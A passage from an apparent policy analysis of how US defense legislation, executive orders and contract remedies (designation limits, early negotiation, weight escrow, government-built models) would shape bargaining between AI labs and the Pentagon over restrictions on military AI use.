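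The bill's rules on weapons have similar gaps. It sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but defines each level by how dangerous a failure would be and doesn't specify how much judgment a person must exercise at either. The under secretary for research and engineering would verify that each system meets the rules. Emil Michael, who demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions, currently holds that post. A verification would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant", so one review could cover several generations of a model.

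The Pentagon could also use a weapon without continuous human monitoring if it found the weapon safer than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't give itself this kind of veto over executive decisions, so a court might not enforce a committee's objection.

The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures for identifying which commanders are responsible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the bill would also require guidelines for AI that recommends targets, even if a person makes the final decision. Those guidelines would cover systems like Maven, which a rule limited to autonomous weapons might miss. MeriTalk also describes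 House provisions for a program to report AI failures and a framework for putting new models into use faster.

Several senators wanted stricter terms. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans and from deploying most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. Adam Schiff introduced a bill on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance systems.

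None of this is law yet. The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9, but a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed on July 14, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, because it needed 60 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December.

Putting AI limits in such a large bill also ties them to disputes over other issues. In *Slotkin statement on voting no in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), Slotkin's office credited her with the "first-ever guardrails" on the Pentagon's use of AI. She voted against the bill anyway because it did nothing about the war in Iran. Small Wars Journal reports that Senator Mark Kelly, who had also written AI limits into the bill, voted no and cited its cost.

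The president has moved faster. In a June 5 memorandum, Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI more quickly and gave them 120 days to find ways to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era directive that emphasized civil rights and privacy.

### How the remedies would change the bargain

A law that limits certain uses would help most with a problem labs can't solve themselves, which is that a lab that insists on restrictions can lose the sale to rivals that don't. In the invented market with equally good rivals, the cautious lab lost because its restrictions made its model worth 15 less to the agency. If a law barred the same uses for every model, they would all lose that 15, and the cautious lab could keep those limits and compete at the same price as the others. The agency would give up the uses but would no longer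 have to negotiate them with each supplier.

But Congress could also side against the labs, by approving a use that a lab opposes or by forbidding agencies to accept any restriction stricter than the law. Anthropic could then no longer argue that the law had failed to keep up. People who want Congress to decide should be ready to accept that result, and they would still have to say whether a lab could refuse to sell to the government.

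Narrower designation powers would protect that choice. Congress could limit both statutes to covert tampering, exclude terms that a supplier states openly, and have someone other than the negotiator assess the risk. In the invented bargain, the certain threat of a designation cut the price of a deal with restrictions from 42.5 to 22.5, so removing the threat would give the lab back 20. But the Pentagon would find it harder to act on a real suspicion that it couldn't yet prove. The change alone would also do little about export controls or Justice Department investigations. Liccardo's failed House amendment was broader in one respect, because it would have barred agencies from using any power to blacklist a company for refusing.

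Settling the terms before a contract is awarded would reduce hold-up. The lab would know the permitted uses before it built a special version of its model, and the Pentagon would know them before it built a targeting system around that model. But the government normally keeps the right to end a contract for its own convenience, so it could still threaten to cancel unless the lab accepted new terms. A cancellation fee large enough to cover the lab's investment in the special version would make cancelling more expensive.

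Early negotiation would not necessarily produce more restrictions, because before an award the Pentagon has several bidders and can tell them all to accept "any lawful use" or stay away. But it would let a lab walk away before it has spent much. The default terms matter too. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that both chambers' bills would give the government broad rights to use a contractor's data by default. If those rights extended to model weights, the Pentagon could have another company alter a lab's model, and the lab would have to bargain to prevent it.

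Keeping several interchangeable suppliers mainly strengthens the government. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has sections on competition in AI buying and on adding alternative models to the Pentagon's AI platform. Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures* reports that the bill would also promote systems that work with more than one vendor's products. With a replacement ready, the Pentagon has less reason to fear a lab's refusal and less excuse to punish the lab for it. Each lab also has less chance of getting its limits accepted, so keeping several suppliers protects military operations but does not protect anyone from surveillance.

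Escrow would address the fear of a sudden cutoff. An independent company would hold a copy of the model's weights and release it to the Pentagon only in specified circumstances, such as the lab going bankrupt or stopping service during a war. Businesses make similar arrangements for important software. Escrow would add little for a model like Claude Gov, because the Pentagon already had a working copy, but it would matter more for OpenAI's cloud service.

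The escrow contract could keep the usage restrictions in force after the release, so the government could keep using the model, but not for new purposes. The lab would lose the leverage of being able to stop service, but it could still withhold its next model. Both sides would have to trust the escrow company, whose copy would be an attractive target for foreign spies. The copy would also need regular replacement, and the Pentagon would need chips and engineers to run it.

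A government-built model would give the Pentagon a fallback that no supplier could withdraw. Even if it were weaker than the best private model, it could help the Pentagon bargain. If it raised the agency's payoff without a deal from 30 to 50, the price of the restricted deal would fall from 42.5 to 32.5, though the lab could still keep its restrictions. If that payoff rose above 55, the agency would have no reason to buy from the lab.

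The government could solve the problem of private vetoes by building its own frontier models. But then there would be no company to negotiate usage restrictions or complain in public, and no outside engineers to notice misuse. The only limits would be those that Congress had written and that courts or inspectors could enforce, so Congress would need to pass them before the government started building.
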